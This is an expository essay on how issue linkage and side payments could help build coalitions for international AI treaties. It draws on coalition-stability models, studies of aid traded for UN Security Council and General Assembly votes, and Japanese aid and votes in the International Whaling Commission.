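# Issue linkage and side payments in building coalitions for AI treaties

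## What issue linkage and side payments are, and why treaties need them

Suppose a government whose companies make advanced AI chips offers to sell them to another government if the buyer signs a treaty limiting how powerful an AI system its laboratories may train. Scholars of international relations call this issue linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement or concessions on another. The chips are a side payment, which is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives in return for joining, voting for or keeping to an agreement.

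Issue linkage can also rest on a threat. A government could threaten to stop selling chips to a buyer unless it signs the treaty, which would be linkage without a payment. Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) calls this threat-induced linkage and sees potential for it in relations between the United States and its allies.

Governments use issue linkage and side payments because treaties are voluntary and restraint means giving up benefits. A state can free ride, gaining from others' restraint without restraining itself. If most governments held back the riskiest AI development, one that continued it would share in the added safety and might also have the market for the most powerful systems largely to itself.

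As of late 2026, no AI agreement between governments limits the training of the most powerful systems, where free riding would probably do the most harm. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in 2024. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding 2025 framework on supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. China initiated the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its members founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

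### Tactical and substantive linkage

Classifications of linkage usually start with the political scientist Ernst Haas. His *Why Collaborate?* (1980) distinguishes tactical linkage, which joins unrelated issues purely for bargaining leverage, from substantive linkage, which joins issues because acting on one affects the other. Laboratories train large AI models on advanced chips, so a seller who ties chip sales to training limits is making a substantive link. Tying training limits to a fishing quota would be tactical.

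Whether a link between issues is substantive depends on what the negotiators believe about cause and effect. Betts (2006), in *Conceptualising Interconnections in Global Governance*, explains that for Haas a substantive link rests on "consensual knowledge", an understanding of causes that the parties share. Two governments that disagree about whether chip exports make dangerous AI more likely will also disagree about whether a deal linking the two is logical or just a pressure tactic.

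Shared knowledge may still not be enough. Haas drew on talks in the 1970s in which the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, pressed for a programme to stabilise commodity prices. Robert Rothstein, whose account Haas used, judged that the programme combined many commodities for tactical reasons only, to keep a very mixed coalition together. The rich and poor countries agreed on many of the economic arguments but still disagreed about whether to act on them, since one side wanted efficiency and the other wanted equity. The common fund they eventually accepted differed from the proposal that had linked the issues.

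*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) argues that linking two issues can work even when they have no real connection. In its main case, President Richard Nixon wanted Japan to restrict its textile exports "voluntarily" between 1969 and 1972. The Council of Economic Advisers and the State Department both advised against it. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, got the restrictions by tying them to an unrelated issue, the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American textile industry, and Washington had similar leverage there, yet Nixon and Kissinger refused to link trade with security in those cases. Musgrave's explanation is that presidents control the agenda and link issues when it suits them, whatever the national interest.

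Betts leans the other way, arguing that negotiators cannot combine subjects at will, because a side payment is persuasive and credible only if the subjects are related and the parties see the relationship. The Okinawa deal fits this argument badly. The American offer was probably credible simply because the United States held the territory and could hand it over. Betts's own later evidence supports his view better. *International Cooperation in the Global Refugee Regime* (Betts 2008) examined four bargaining processes that the UN refugee agency convened between 1980 and 2005 to persuade rich countries to help with refugees in poor ones. Two led to significant cooperation and two failed. He found that rich countries contributed when protecting refugees far away affected their own concerns about migration, security or trade, and when the agency made them see the connection, so no one had to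 invent a separate reward for them.

The two kinds of linkage probably differ in how long they keep states in a treaty. A state that signed for an unrelated benefit has reason to stay while the benefit lasts, whereas a state that signed because it saw a real connection between the issues still has its reason after negotiations end. This is only a rough expectation, because beliefs about causes also change and an unrelated benefit can be permanent.

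### How adding an issue makes or breaks a deal

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines what happens when parties add or remove subjects from a negotiation, though negotiators often treat the list of subjects as fixed. Its central idea is the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

The chip example, with invented numbers, shows what he meant. Suppose that signing the AI treaty would leave the buyer 2 worse off and the seller 3 better off. The buyer refuses, since it gets nothing in return. Selling the chips would leave the seller 1 worse off, because it gives up some of its lead, and the buyer 3 better off. The seller refuses that too. Linking the two leaves the seller 2 better off and the buyer 1 better off, so adding a subject has created a zone of possible agreement where none existed.

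Now suppose that someone in the seller's government insists on adding a border dispute, and that the concession demanded is worth 1 to the seller and costs the buyer 4. The package now leaves the buyer 3 worse off, so it walks away from a treaty it was ready to sign. Sebenius also allowed for cases where one side gains by using power. If the seller can threaten to end existing trade worth 5 to the buyer, the buyer will sign and lose 2 to avoid losing 5, although it would have been better off if nobody had linked that trade to the treaty.

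He also warned of unintended complexity, unforeseen interrelations, and the burden of negotiating and gathering information on more fronts. Later theorists have found that even a well-meant package has mixed effects. In *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2001) modelled countries that trade with and pollute one another, to study the effects of a rule requiring any agreement to cover both subjects. The rule made cooperation easier in some cases, harder in others, and sometimes made no difference.

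### Why voluntary treaties stay small

No third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which environmental treaties would hold anyway. He used two models, one in which states decide once whether to sign and another in which they interact repeatedly, and concluded from both that self-enforcing treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

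Economists usually judge whether a treaty coalition is stable using a test from a 1983 analysis of price-fixing cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. To apply the test, modellers assume that members choose together what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

In a simple model with ten identical states, restraint means keeping AI training below an agreed limit. When a state restrains itself, every state gains 1, itself included, but the restrained state also loses 2.5. No state will act alone, since it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 10 and lose 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5.

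Members of a treaty consider how their restraint benefits one another as well as themselves. If one state's restraint is worth 1 to each member and the state gives up 2.5 to provide it, two members won't act because their combined benefit is only 2, but three members will because theirs is 3.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
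| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none left | 9 |

A treaty with three members is stable. Each member gets only 0.5, but if one left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and everyone would get zero. A fourth state would get 1.5 inside the treaty and gets 3 outside it, so it stays out. In any treaty with more than three members, each member would gain 1.5 by leaving. The ten states together get 22.5 when they could have had 75, and each of the seven outside the treaty gets six times as much as each member.

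Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review three decades of models of international environmental agreements in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) found that without extra incentives only a few countries join, typically two or three. Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis later found that, with the benefit and cost curves economists most often assume, at most four join, however many countries there are in total.

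Large treaties can also be stable, but in this kind of model full membership comes when members gain little from the treaty. If the cost of restraint in the example rises from 2.5 to 9.5, no state restrains itself unless all ten do. No state can be spared, so all ten sign, but each gains only 0.5, for a total of 5.

These results depend on what a state expects to happen after it leaves. The table assumes that the remaining members of a larger treaty carry on without it. Other theorists, including Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, assume that one exit ends the whole agreement. If the ten states believed that, each would expect 7.5 from staying and zero from leaving, so all of them would stay. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis took a position in between, in which a state thinking of leaving works out who would follow it. With that kind of foresight, treaties of six and nine of the ten states are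 stable, as well as treaties of three. A member of a six-state treaty gets 3.5. If it left, the treaty would shrink to three members, and it would get 3. The limit of three therefore holds only if governments are short-sighted. It is hard to say how far ahead real governments look, but it matters a good deal for AI, where an exit by a leading state might well end the treaty.

The assumption of identical states is a bigger problem. Betts objects to it in the case of refugees, because poor countries host most of the refugees while rich ones have most of the resources. He prefers a model called a suasion game, in which a strong party has little interest in cooperating and a weak party must either accept what the strong one offers or hurt itself more by refusing. AI looks closer to a suasion game than to a game among ten identical states, since a few states host the companies that train the most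 capable systems and the rest mostly buy from them. The weak party then has to find something the strong one wants.

### What it takes to bring in a fourth state

In the ten-state example, a side payment seems clearly worthwhile. The fourth state loses 1.5 by joining, so it needs at least 1.5 in compensation. Its restraint gives each of the other nine states 1, so they could pay about 0.17 each and still gain about 0.83. But each would prefer that the others paid, so the payment creates its own free-rider problem.

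The worse difficulty is that paying a fourth state to join removes the original three members' reason to stay. When there were only three, each knew that its exit would end the treaty, but once there are four, any one of them can leave and the other three will carry on, so the leaver's payoff rises from 1.5 to 3. The payment therefore works only if the original three remain bound. Paying all four 1.5 each to stay would cost 6, which is all that the six outsiders gain from the fourth state's restraint.

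One way to keep states in a treaty is to impose a cost on leaving. Grabisch and colleagues found that such an exit cost can produce a larger stable coalition. In the ten-state example, an exit cost of more than 1.5 would keep every member from leaving, whatever the coalition's size. It would not attract new members, and might make a cautious government slower to sign.

Linkage can give states a reason both to join a treaty and to stay in it. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes transfers and issue linkage as probably the most popular proposals for enlarging coalitions. In linkage, countries commit to negotiating two issues jointly, such as the environment and a related economic question. Suppose only members of the AI treaty get access to a technology worth slightly more than 1.5 to each of them. Each state is then better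 off as a member however many others join, so all ten sign. Even if the technology cost as much to provide as it was worth, about 15 for ten states, the treaty would raise their combined payoff from 22.5 to 75.

Limiting a benefit to members is hard to sustain. The provider has to refuse good customers who stay outside, year after year, and its own exporters will object. A rival supplier who sells something similar without conditions removes most of the incentive to join. This is a practical concern for AI chips because the United States and China each lead a coalition and each wants members.

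### A vote, a signature and continued compliance

A state that accepts a side payment may owe a vote, a signature or continued compliance in return, and some of these are much harder for the payer to secure than others.

A vote happens on a known day, and if the ballot is open, the government that sought the vote can check it within the hour. The voter may also give up very little, since many resolutions are not binding. But a government that votes now in exchange for another's vote on a different text next year has to trust a promise it cannot enforce. *Levels of Linkage*, a study of why states so often reach consensus in bodies such as the UN Security Council and the European Union, uses this difficulty as part of its case against explanations that rely on trades across separate agreements.

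A signature is public as well, but it concerns future conduct, and under most treaties a state must also ratify, or complete its own approval procedure, before the terms bind it. A government that collects its reward at the signing ceremony therefore has it before the expensive work of complying begins. In the ten-state example, the fourth state would save 1.5 by quitting, however much the others had paid it to join. If those figures recur every year, a lump sum will not keep it in the treaty. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, after signing it.

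Treaty members must comply for years, and others can observe only part of what they do. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, address a gap in the theory. A treaty is called "self-enforcing" when no country wants to join or leave, but this leaves open who makes the members do what they promised. Even in the stable treaty of three, a member that secretly kept training large systems would receive 2 from the others' restraint and give up nothing, compared with 0.5 for keeping its word. The treaty holds because the other two would notice if a member left and would stop restraining themselves. Hidden cheating removes that safeguard, and an AI training run inside a data centre is hard to observe from abroad.

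What a linkage can secure depends on its design. Vaaßen summarises a classification by the economist Giovanni Maggi. Under negotiation linkage, governments settle two subjects in one bargain, which may be enough to win a signature. Under participation linkage, a state that refuses to join one agreement faces punishment under another that already exists. Under enforcement linkage, a state that breaks its commitments on one subject faces sanctions on the other as well. Only enforcement linkage is aimed directly at conduct after signature.

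Writers on issue linkage have often claimed that it makes states more likely to reach an agreement and keeps them committed afterwards. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, observed that neither claim had direct, systematic evidence behind it, only some suggestive cases and a few indirect tests. His own test used military alliances, which are a different kind of treaty. For AI, a durable commitment is one that states keep after the circumstances that led them to sign have changed. Studies of these bargains therefore need to establish whether linkage changed who joined or how they voted, and whether the commitment survived once the payments stopped or relations soured. Evidence on votes is the easiest to find, because the United Nations records how states voted and the larger donors publish how much aid they gave.

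## Aid for votes in the Security Council and the General Assembly

Aid for votes is foreign aid that a government gives, raises or cuts to influence how another state votes in an international body. In 2008, for example, Iran paid the Solomon Islands $200,000 for future votes against Israel in the UN General Assembly. Such deals are legal and fairly routine between states, as *International Vote Buying* (2013) points out, although inside most countries they would count as bribery or election fraud.

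Most of the evidence comes from two UN bodies. The Security Council has 15 members, and its decisions, such as sanctions, bind every UN member state. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. The other ten members serve for two years, and a resolution needs nine votes to pass. In the General Assembly every state has a vote, but the resolutions are not binding. A donor therefore has more reason to pay an elected member of the Council than a state that votes only in the General Assembly, but only during the member's two-year term.

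### What a Council seat is worth

Governments that vote with the United States often receive more American aid, but this is weak evidence that the aid rewards their votes, because Washington might help its friends however they voted. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, addressed this problem by comparing the aid each country received while on the Council with the aid it received while off it.

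Winning a seat is not random, since regional groups nominate candidates and the Assembly elects them. States that give more aid are more likely to win, according to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (Uzonyi, 2025). But no elected member may serve two terms in a row, so a country leaves on a fixed date whether or not its relations with Washington have changed. Which world events fall during its term is also mostly luck. Cameroon and Angola began campaigning for their seats long before anyone knew that the United States would want Council votes for invading Iraq in 2003.

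Kuziemko and Werker used records of American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, and of aid from UN agencies from 1960 to 2001. After allowing for each country's usual level of aid, worldwide changes from year to year and regional trends, they found that a Security Council seat raised American aid by 59 per cent and UN aid by 8 per cent.

They then sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the quietest third of years, Council members received almost no extra American aid. In the busiest third, their American aid rose by nearly 170 per cent and their UN aid by 53 per cent. For a typical developing country, a seat was worth about $16 million a year in American aid, and $45 million in a busy year.

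The timing of the aid also looks like payment for votes. The table shows Kuziemko and Werker's estimates, converted to percentage changes from a country's usual level of aid.

| Year | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the election | −4% | 0% |
| Election year | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after leaving | +22% | +13% |
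| Second year after leaving | +16% | +4% |

Aid did not stay high after a country left the Security Council, as it should have if the seat had simply drawn attention to the country's poverty. Nor did aid start rising before the election, as it should have if donors were responding to the country's growing importance. UN aid falls more slowly than American aid partly because UN figures record money when agencies pay it out, while American figures record it when Washington commits it.

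The 59 per cent average rise in American aid meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, and the 8 per cent rise in UN aid is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise in American aid in busy years is better supported, but its size depends on countries that went from no American aid to some. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the years in which a country received none, the increase fell from about 170 per cent to about 40 per cent.

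The extra UN money came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, whose aid to members rose by 63 per cent in busy years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been an American. Aid from other agencies showed no clear pattern, which suggests that the increase came from American influence rather than a general trading of favours among members.

Kuziemko and Werker could not show that aid changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the money. Sponsors also tend to count likely supporters before they call a vote, and the 2003 resolution on invading Iraq was never put to one.

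### Yemen's vote in 1990

Aid can also fall. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Yemen was the only Arab member of the Council. It did not vote on the first resolution condemning the invasion, saying it had no instructions, and abstained on the trade embargo, as the Los Angeles Times' *Condemning Iraq* reported. On 29 November, Yemen and Cuba voted against Resolution 678, which authorised force against Iraq. Twelve members voted in favour and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council resolution 678 (1990)* (1990).

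Yemen's ambassador to the UN described the lobbying in an interview, MERIP's *Eventually There Can Only Be an Arab Solution* (1991). US Secretary of State James Baker had visited the foreign ministers of the other members. The *New York Times* quoted an American official as calling Yemen's vote "the most expensive vote you'll ever take". The United States then cut off Yemen's entire $70 million aid package, according to *Bush Used Unscrupulous Ways for U.N. Resolution* (Cohn, 2002).

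Some members that cooperated did better. China had threatened a veto. Right after it abstained, Washington stopped blocking a $140 million World Bank loan to Beijing, according to Henry Gonzalez, a member of Congress whom Dreher, Lang and colleagues quote in *Bilateral or Multilateral?* An opinion article, Common Dreams (2010), adds that Colombia, Ethiopia and Zaire all took American rewards for voting yes. Much of this comes from critics of the war, and the ambassador said many members had voted the way they wanted.

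The threat did not change Yemen's vote, and most of the rewards were unnecessary for passing the resolution. Even if Colombia, Ethiopia and Zaire had all voted no, the resolution would have had the nine votes it needed. China's abstention was essential because a veto would have stopped the resolution. If the loan bought that abstention, the money was well spent, because the authority to use force remained after China received the loan and China, unlike a treaty member, had nothing further to do.

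### Whether the money follows the votes

If the United States is buying votes with aid, members that vote against it should get less. Dreher, Lang and colleagues tested this using 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015, including 230 that a permanent member vetoed and 41 that fell short of a majority. For each year, they separated the elected members that agreed with the United States on every vote from those that disagreed at least once.

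A test of one disagreement is less harsh than it may seem, because most resolutions pass without opposition and unanimity is valuable in itself. Dreher and colleagues cite research in which unanimous approval by the Council raised American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. That may be why the United States courted more members in 1990 than it needed.

Security Council members that always agreed with the United States received 42 per cent more American aid than usual, and their loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank were each 51 per cent larger. Members that disagreed even once had no significant increase in any of the three. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans, but not for World Bank loans. Regardless of votes, membership raised American aid by only about 18 per cent in these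 data, much less than Kuziemko and Werker found with an earlier period and a broader measure of aid.

In their main argument, Dreher and colleagues expected the United States to reward friendly countries openly with its own aid and to leave the "dirty work" of rewarding others to the IMF and the World Bank, through loans. Voters at home may object if their government suddenly rewards an unfriendly country, but few of them follow the two institutions, where the United States has great influence.

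Countries that already received American aid got more of it when they voted with Washington, but their loans did not increase significantly. For countries that had received no American aid, voting with Washington was associated with IMF loans more than 200 per cent larger and World Bank loans more than 150 per cent larger. American aid to Tanzania, which the paper classes as fairly friendly, rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Bangladesh was drifting away from Washington in 1979, and its American aid fell that year while its IMF commitments rose from zero to $85 million. Lending by two development banks in which the United States has little or no influence did not follow this pattern.

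These results are strong evidence that the United States rewards loyal members, but weaker evidence that the rewards change votes, since a government might move closer to Washington for its own reasons and receive the money anyway. That explanation is less likely because the pattern held when Dreher and colleagues controlled for how closely each country voted with the United States in the Assembly, though they accept that they cannot rule out hidden causes. Alexander and Rooney (2019) also concluded that the United States buys Council votes with aid.

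### What the money does to the countries that take it

A seat on the Security Council may harm the country that holds it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, found that members' economies shrank by 3.5 per cent relative to those of comparable countries over the two-year term and the two years after it. Members also became less democratic and restricted the press more, and the harm was worst in non-democracies. They attribute this to aid given for political favours, which lets leaders pay off their supporters without depending on taxpayers.

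The damage seems too large for the extra aid to have caused. In an economy of $10 billion, 3.5 per cent is $350 million, while two years of the typical extra American aid come to $32 million.

In *Misplaced Blame*, Bashir and Lim (2013) looked only at countries whose aid did not rise while they were on the Council. Those countries did badly too, and the undemocratic ones did worst, so extra aid could hardly be the cause. Bashir and Lim suggested that members may govern worse because they fear international punishment less, or that countries that win seats differ from others in some way researchers have missed.

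Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) replied in *Aid* that aid is only one kind of easy money and that donors also use loans to bribe members. This weakens Bashir and Lim's test, because a country that received no extra aid may have received extra loans. It does not rule out their other explanations. A seat also has benefits, and Smith and Vreeland (2023) found in *UN Security Council membership* that other states are less likely to attack a country while it serves on the Council.

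If aid given for votes does harm the countries that receive it, and easy money is the cause, the payments benefit leaders more than their countries. A successor government would then have little reason to honour a bargain that enriched its predecessor, which would matter more for a treaty than for a vote.

### Votes in the General Assembly

American law has linked aid to General Assembly votes since the 1980s. A 1983 law restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed the American position. Congress removed that restriction in 1990, but the State Department kept reporting how each country voted, and aid officials had to consider each country's record on the votes the department called important.

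Studies had long disagreed about whether aid buys votes. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2006; journal version 2008), Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele suspected that this was because earlier studies added all kinds of aid together. A government can spend a cash grant as it likes, so it should value one more than a road project or a grant it must spend on American goods. Dreher and his colleagues measured how often each of 143 countries voted the same way as the United States from 1973 to 2002, counting shared abstentions and absences as agreement.

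General budget support and grants without purchasing conditions were the main kinds of American aid that brought recipients' votes closer to the American position. The other large Western donors and Japan showed no comparable pattern. The difference between kinds of aid is some evidence that the money matters, because most kinds should track votes if friendship explained everything. It is not conclusive, because a donor may give such aid only to governments it already trusts.

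David Carter and Randall Stone (2015) modelled the exchange of aid for votes as a two-step game. A country first votes for or against the American position on an issue the State Department has called important. The United States then decides whether to add to the aid it has promised, withhold some of it or do nothing. Carter and Stone estimated the second step first, to find out which countries could expect reward or punishment, and used those expectations to explain the votes. The model can therefore distinguish a country that defied the United States out of conviction from one that expected no consequences.

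Democracies voted with the United States on important issues 41 per cent of the time, and other countries 29 per cent. In the model, incentives explain this gap better than shared values do. Without incentives, democracies would have opposed Washington more often, because their leaders must answer to voters who dislike much of its foreign policy. They went along because American promises and threats to them were more believable. Congress likes aid to democracies, and many of the autocracies that receive large sums are allies that the United States needs too much to punish.

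The important resolutions all passed comfortably, so no payment decided an outcome. Carter and Stone concluded that the United States was buying votes to look less isolated.

Their results are sensitive to how the model is built. Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2019), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, repeated the analysis and judged that a mis-specified model probably produced some of the findings. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, examined 93 developing countries and again found that voting with the United States affected the aid that donors committed, as did the size and make-up of a country's delegation in New York. Kamanga looks at the exchange from the recipients' side, with governments using their votes to attract aid.

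Small states may also be easier to sway because a government with few diplomats cannot work out a position on everything the Assembly discusses. *Why do state change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* links limited capacity to changes of vote, and dependence on aid to inconsistent voting. If a government has hardly considered a subject, a donor can probably buy its vote cheaply, and another donor can probably reverse it just as cheaply.

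### Chinese money

Evidence on China is more mixed. Smith and Vreeland list China, the United States, Japan and Germany as donors that research has found to favour elected Council members, but other researchers have found that China gives Council members less aid.

Chen (2025), in *Strategies of a Rising Power*, found no relationship between a Council seat and Chinese finance, and looked for political lending in regional organisations instead. The chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) rotates every year, and the chair of the African Union rotates among Africa's regions, so, as with the Council, a country's turn has little to do with its relations with the donor. Governments received seven times more in commitments from Chinese government agencies in years when they held the chair, an increase of about $90 million for the average project. Lending by Chinese state banks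 did not rise.

A chair can keep a subject off the agenda, which may be worth more than a vote. In July 2012 Cambodia, then chair of ASEAN, blocked the group's usual joint statement because of language criticising China's conduct in the South China Sea. Two months later China pledged more than $500 million in loans and grants and thanked Cambodia for its role as chair. The timing does not prove that China paid for the decision, but later chairs could see that a large aid pledge had followed it.

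Chen reports that studies of the General Assembly conflict. One finds that countries that vote with China receive more Chinese loans but not more aid, and another, on Africa, finds the reverse.

### The Jerusalem vote of 2017

In most Assembly votes it is hard to tell whether a country's vote was bought, because the bargaining is private and friendly countries receive aid anyway. In December 2017, however, the United States openly threatened to cut aid over a vote. President Donald Trump had recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital, and the United States had vetoed a Council resolution criticising the decision. The day before the Assembly voted on a similar resolution, Trump said he would cut aid to countries that voted against the United States.

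On 21 December the resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. Three weeks earlier, before the American decision, the Assembly had passed its regular resolution on Jerusalem by 151 to 6, with 9 abstentions. Relations between governments do not usually change in three weeks, so the loss of 23 yes votes roughly measures the effect of whatever else had changed.

The threat probably explains only part of it. The December text targeted a decision by the American president, and some governments may have abstained to avoid a quarrel. Six members of the European Union abstained, including Poland and Hungary, although they had little American aid to lose. Canada moved away from Washington, from voting no in November to abstaining in December.

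Even if the threat caused the whole drop, it moved fewer than one in six earlier supporters. Afghanistan, Egypt, Iraq and Jordan all received large amounts of American aid, and all four voted yes. This fits what Carter and Stone found about credibility, because the United States gave those governments money for reasons of its own and would have hurt itself by stopping. The United States did not make a general cut in aid to the 128 countries that voted yes.

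Quiet rewards may work better than public threats on votes about Israel. When Dreher, Lang and colleagues counted only Council votes concerning Israel, members that sided with the United States still received more money. A government can accept a loan without explaining its vote, but giving in to a public threat is humiliating, particularly over Jerusalem.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025. In March it said it was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and in July it moved what was left into the State Department. Other donors were also cutting aid, including Sweden, which is reducing its aid budget from 56 to 53 billion kronor a year for 2026 to 2028, according to EBA (2026), a Swedish body that evaluates aid. EBA considers the lost money nearly impossible to replace, since governments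 gave $230 billion in 2023 and private foundations only $11 billion.

Washington now has less aid to offer for a vote, and it cannot threaten to end programmes that ended last year. It still has military aid, access to its market, and its influence over the IMF and the World Bank. IMF and World Bank loans may become relatively more important, although Dreher, Lang and colleagues warn that using the institutions this way too often would ruin the reputation for independence that makes them useful. Debt crises could also have increased Washington's influence. *Shifting political influence*, a paper on how such crises affect Assembly votes, predicted that Western aid would regain some importance for a while, because Chinese rescue loans carry high interest and do not reduce what a country owes.

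China has not simply taken over. It lent and granted more than $2.2 trillion abroad between 2000 and 2023, by EBA's count, and *Is China headed toward becoming the next aid superpower?* (Tamonan, 2025) reports renewed debate about whether it will fill the gap. But African countries now pay China more than they receive from it in new loans, according to MyJoyOnline's *African nations now send more money to China than they receive* (2026).

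The 2025 cuts to American aid may do more lasting damage to the credibility of American promises than to the budget for buying votes. Aid influences votes only if a government believes that loyalty will keep the money coming. Long-standing partners such as Liberia lost programmes even though they had not changed sides, so a government weighing a new American offer has good reason to want the benefit before it votes.

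## Japanese aid and votes in the whaling commission

Bought votes are easier to detect in the International Whaling Commission (IWC) than in the United Nations, because the commission deals with only one subject. Since 1982 Japan has supported commercial whaling there, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France have opposed it. When a poorer member changes sides, researchers can check whether its aid from Japan changes too.

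### The commission's rules

The commission administers the 1946 whaling convention. Any country can join for a modest fee, even one that has never hunted whales and has no coast, such as Switzerland or Mongolia. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A vote from St Kitts and Nevis therefore counts as much as one from the United States, and would probably cost much less to win.

The commission can pass a resolution by simple majority, but resolutions are not binding. Catch limits and whale sanctuaries are in the Schedule, the binding part of the treaty. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the members voting, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026). A member that formally objects in time does not have to follow the change.

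In 1982 the commission amended its Schedule to impose a moratorium on commercial whaling from 1986. The moratorium passed because the commission's membership had grown rapidly since 1976, mostly through wealthy countries that did no commercial whaling. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, according to the *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) by IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. Japan later withdrew its objection.

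Issue linkage helps to explain why Japan accepted the moratorium, which it then spent three decades trying to undo. The United States had threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, and the legal scholar David Caron concluded in 1995 that without such sanctions Japan and several other countries would have continued commercial whaling. Even after accepting the moratorium, Japan kept killing whales under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows.

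### How both sides gained members

The commission grew from 40 members in 1991 to 70 in 2006. By 2005, 25 members that received foreign aid were voting with Japan, about 65 per cent of the aid recipients in the commission. Some, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali, were new members with no history of whaling. Others had switched, such as Antigua and Barbuda, which voted with Japan on 15 per cent of proposals in 1995 and on all of them in 1997.

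The anti-whaling side grew as well. Between 2000 and 2006 it gained seven members that were too rich to receive aid, many of them from the European Union. British diplomats reportedly persuaded many countries to join, though not in return for aid. Today 24 of the 27 EU states belong to the commission, and the EU sets a common position for them before each meeting.

Accusations that Japan was buying votes go back at least to 2000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales* reported a claim by Atherton Martin, a former minister in Dominica, that Japan was paying the island's membership dues and had paid for one of its delegates to travel to a meeting. Dominica's commissioner denied this and said the island voted on principle. In 2010 the *Sunday Times* alleged that officials from six countries were involved in a vote-buying scheme. According to a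 summary of the report on Jonathan Turley's blog, officials admitted voting with the whalers because of Japanese aid, and some described envelopes of cash for travel and hotels.

Japan has always denied using aid to buy votes. Joji Morishita of its Fisheries Agency told The Japan Times (*the price of stalemate*, 2007) that Japan sent aid to more than 160 countries, including many that opposed whaling, and that the money had nothing to do with politics. According to Grist's *Japan accused of buying pro-whaling votes*, Japanese officials said new members had joined the commission because scientific evidence showed that some whale populations were recovering.

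Morishita's argument is inconclusive because a donor can help 160 countries and still give more to those that vote with it. The relevant test is whether a country's aid rises when its vote changes.

### What the studies of aid found

In *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007), Miller and Dolsak found that Japanese aid was significantly associated with the commission votes of 26 developing countries from 1999 to 2004. The result held under several statistical methods. Jonathan Strand and John Tuman published another study of Japanese aid and whaling votes in 2012. An earlier version, from 2009, covered very small states in Latin America and the Caribbean.

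Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, criticised the 2007 study and the 2009 version of Strand and Tuman's paper. Both covered only Japanese aid, so they could not show whether other donors had raised their aid to the same countries at the same time. Both also left out any reward for joining the commission. When Dippel repeated the analyses and allowed for each country's usual level of aid, the results disappeared.

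Dippel's study covers 148 countries that received aid between 1982 and 2006, and four donors: Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and France. His voting records start in 1991. He counted a country as pro-whaling in any year when it voted with Japan on more than 75 per cent of proposals. For most members, the share of votes cast with Japan was close to 0 or 100 per cent.

His method compares a country's aid before and after it starts voting with Japan, then compares that change with the change in countries that did not switch, and finally compares Japan's behaviour with that of the anti-whaling donors. If a country had simply become more deserving or better connected, all four donors should have given it more.

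When a country voted with Japan, its Japanese aid was about $11 per person a year higher, while its aid from the average anti-whaling donor was $8 to $12 lower. Japan's aid averaged only $7 per person across all the recipients in Dippel's study. The results barely changed when Dippel controlled for trade, income and how often the country agreed with each donor in the UN General Assembly.

He also followed aid from year to year as countries joined the pro-whaling side. The table shows the change in annual aid per person from its level more than five years before they joined.

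| Year | Japan | Average anti-whaling donor |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before | $0 | −$9 |
| Two years before | $0 | −$12 |
| One year before | $0 | −$12 |
| Year of joining | +$6 | −$12 |
| One year after | +$9 | −$14 |
| Two years after | +$18 | −$18 |
| Three or more years after | +$18 | −$19 |

Japan's aid to a country rose only after that country had joined its side, and it then stayed higher, which looks like payment for votes. By contrast, a Security Council member loses most of its extra aid soon after its term ends. The whaling votes were also cheap, since aid of $18 per person comes to less than $1.3 million a year in a country of 70,000 people, roughly the population of Dominica.

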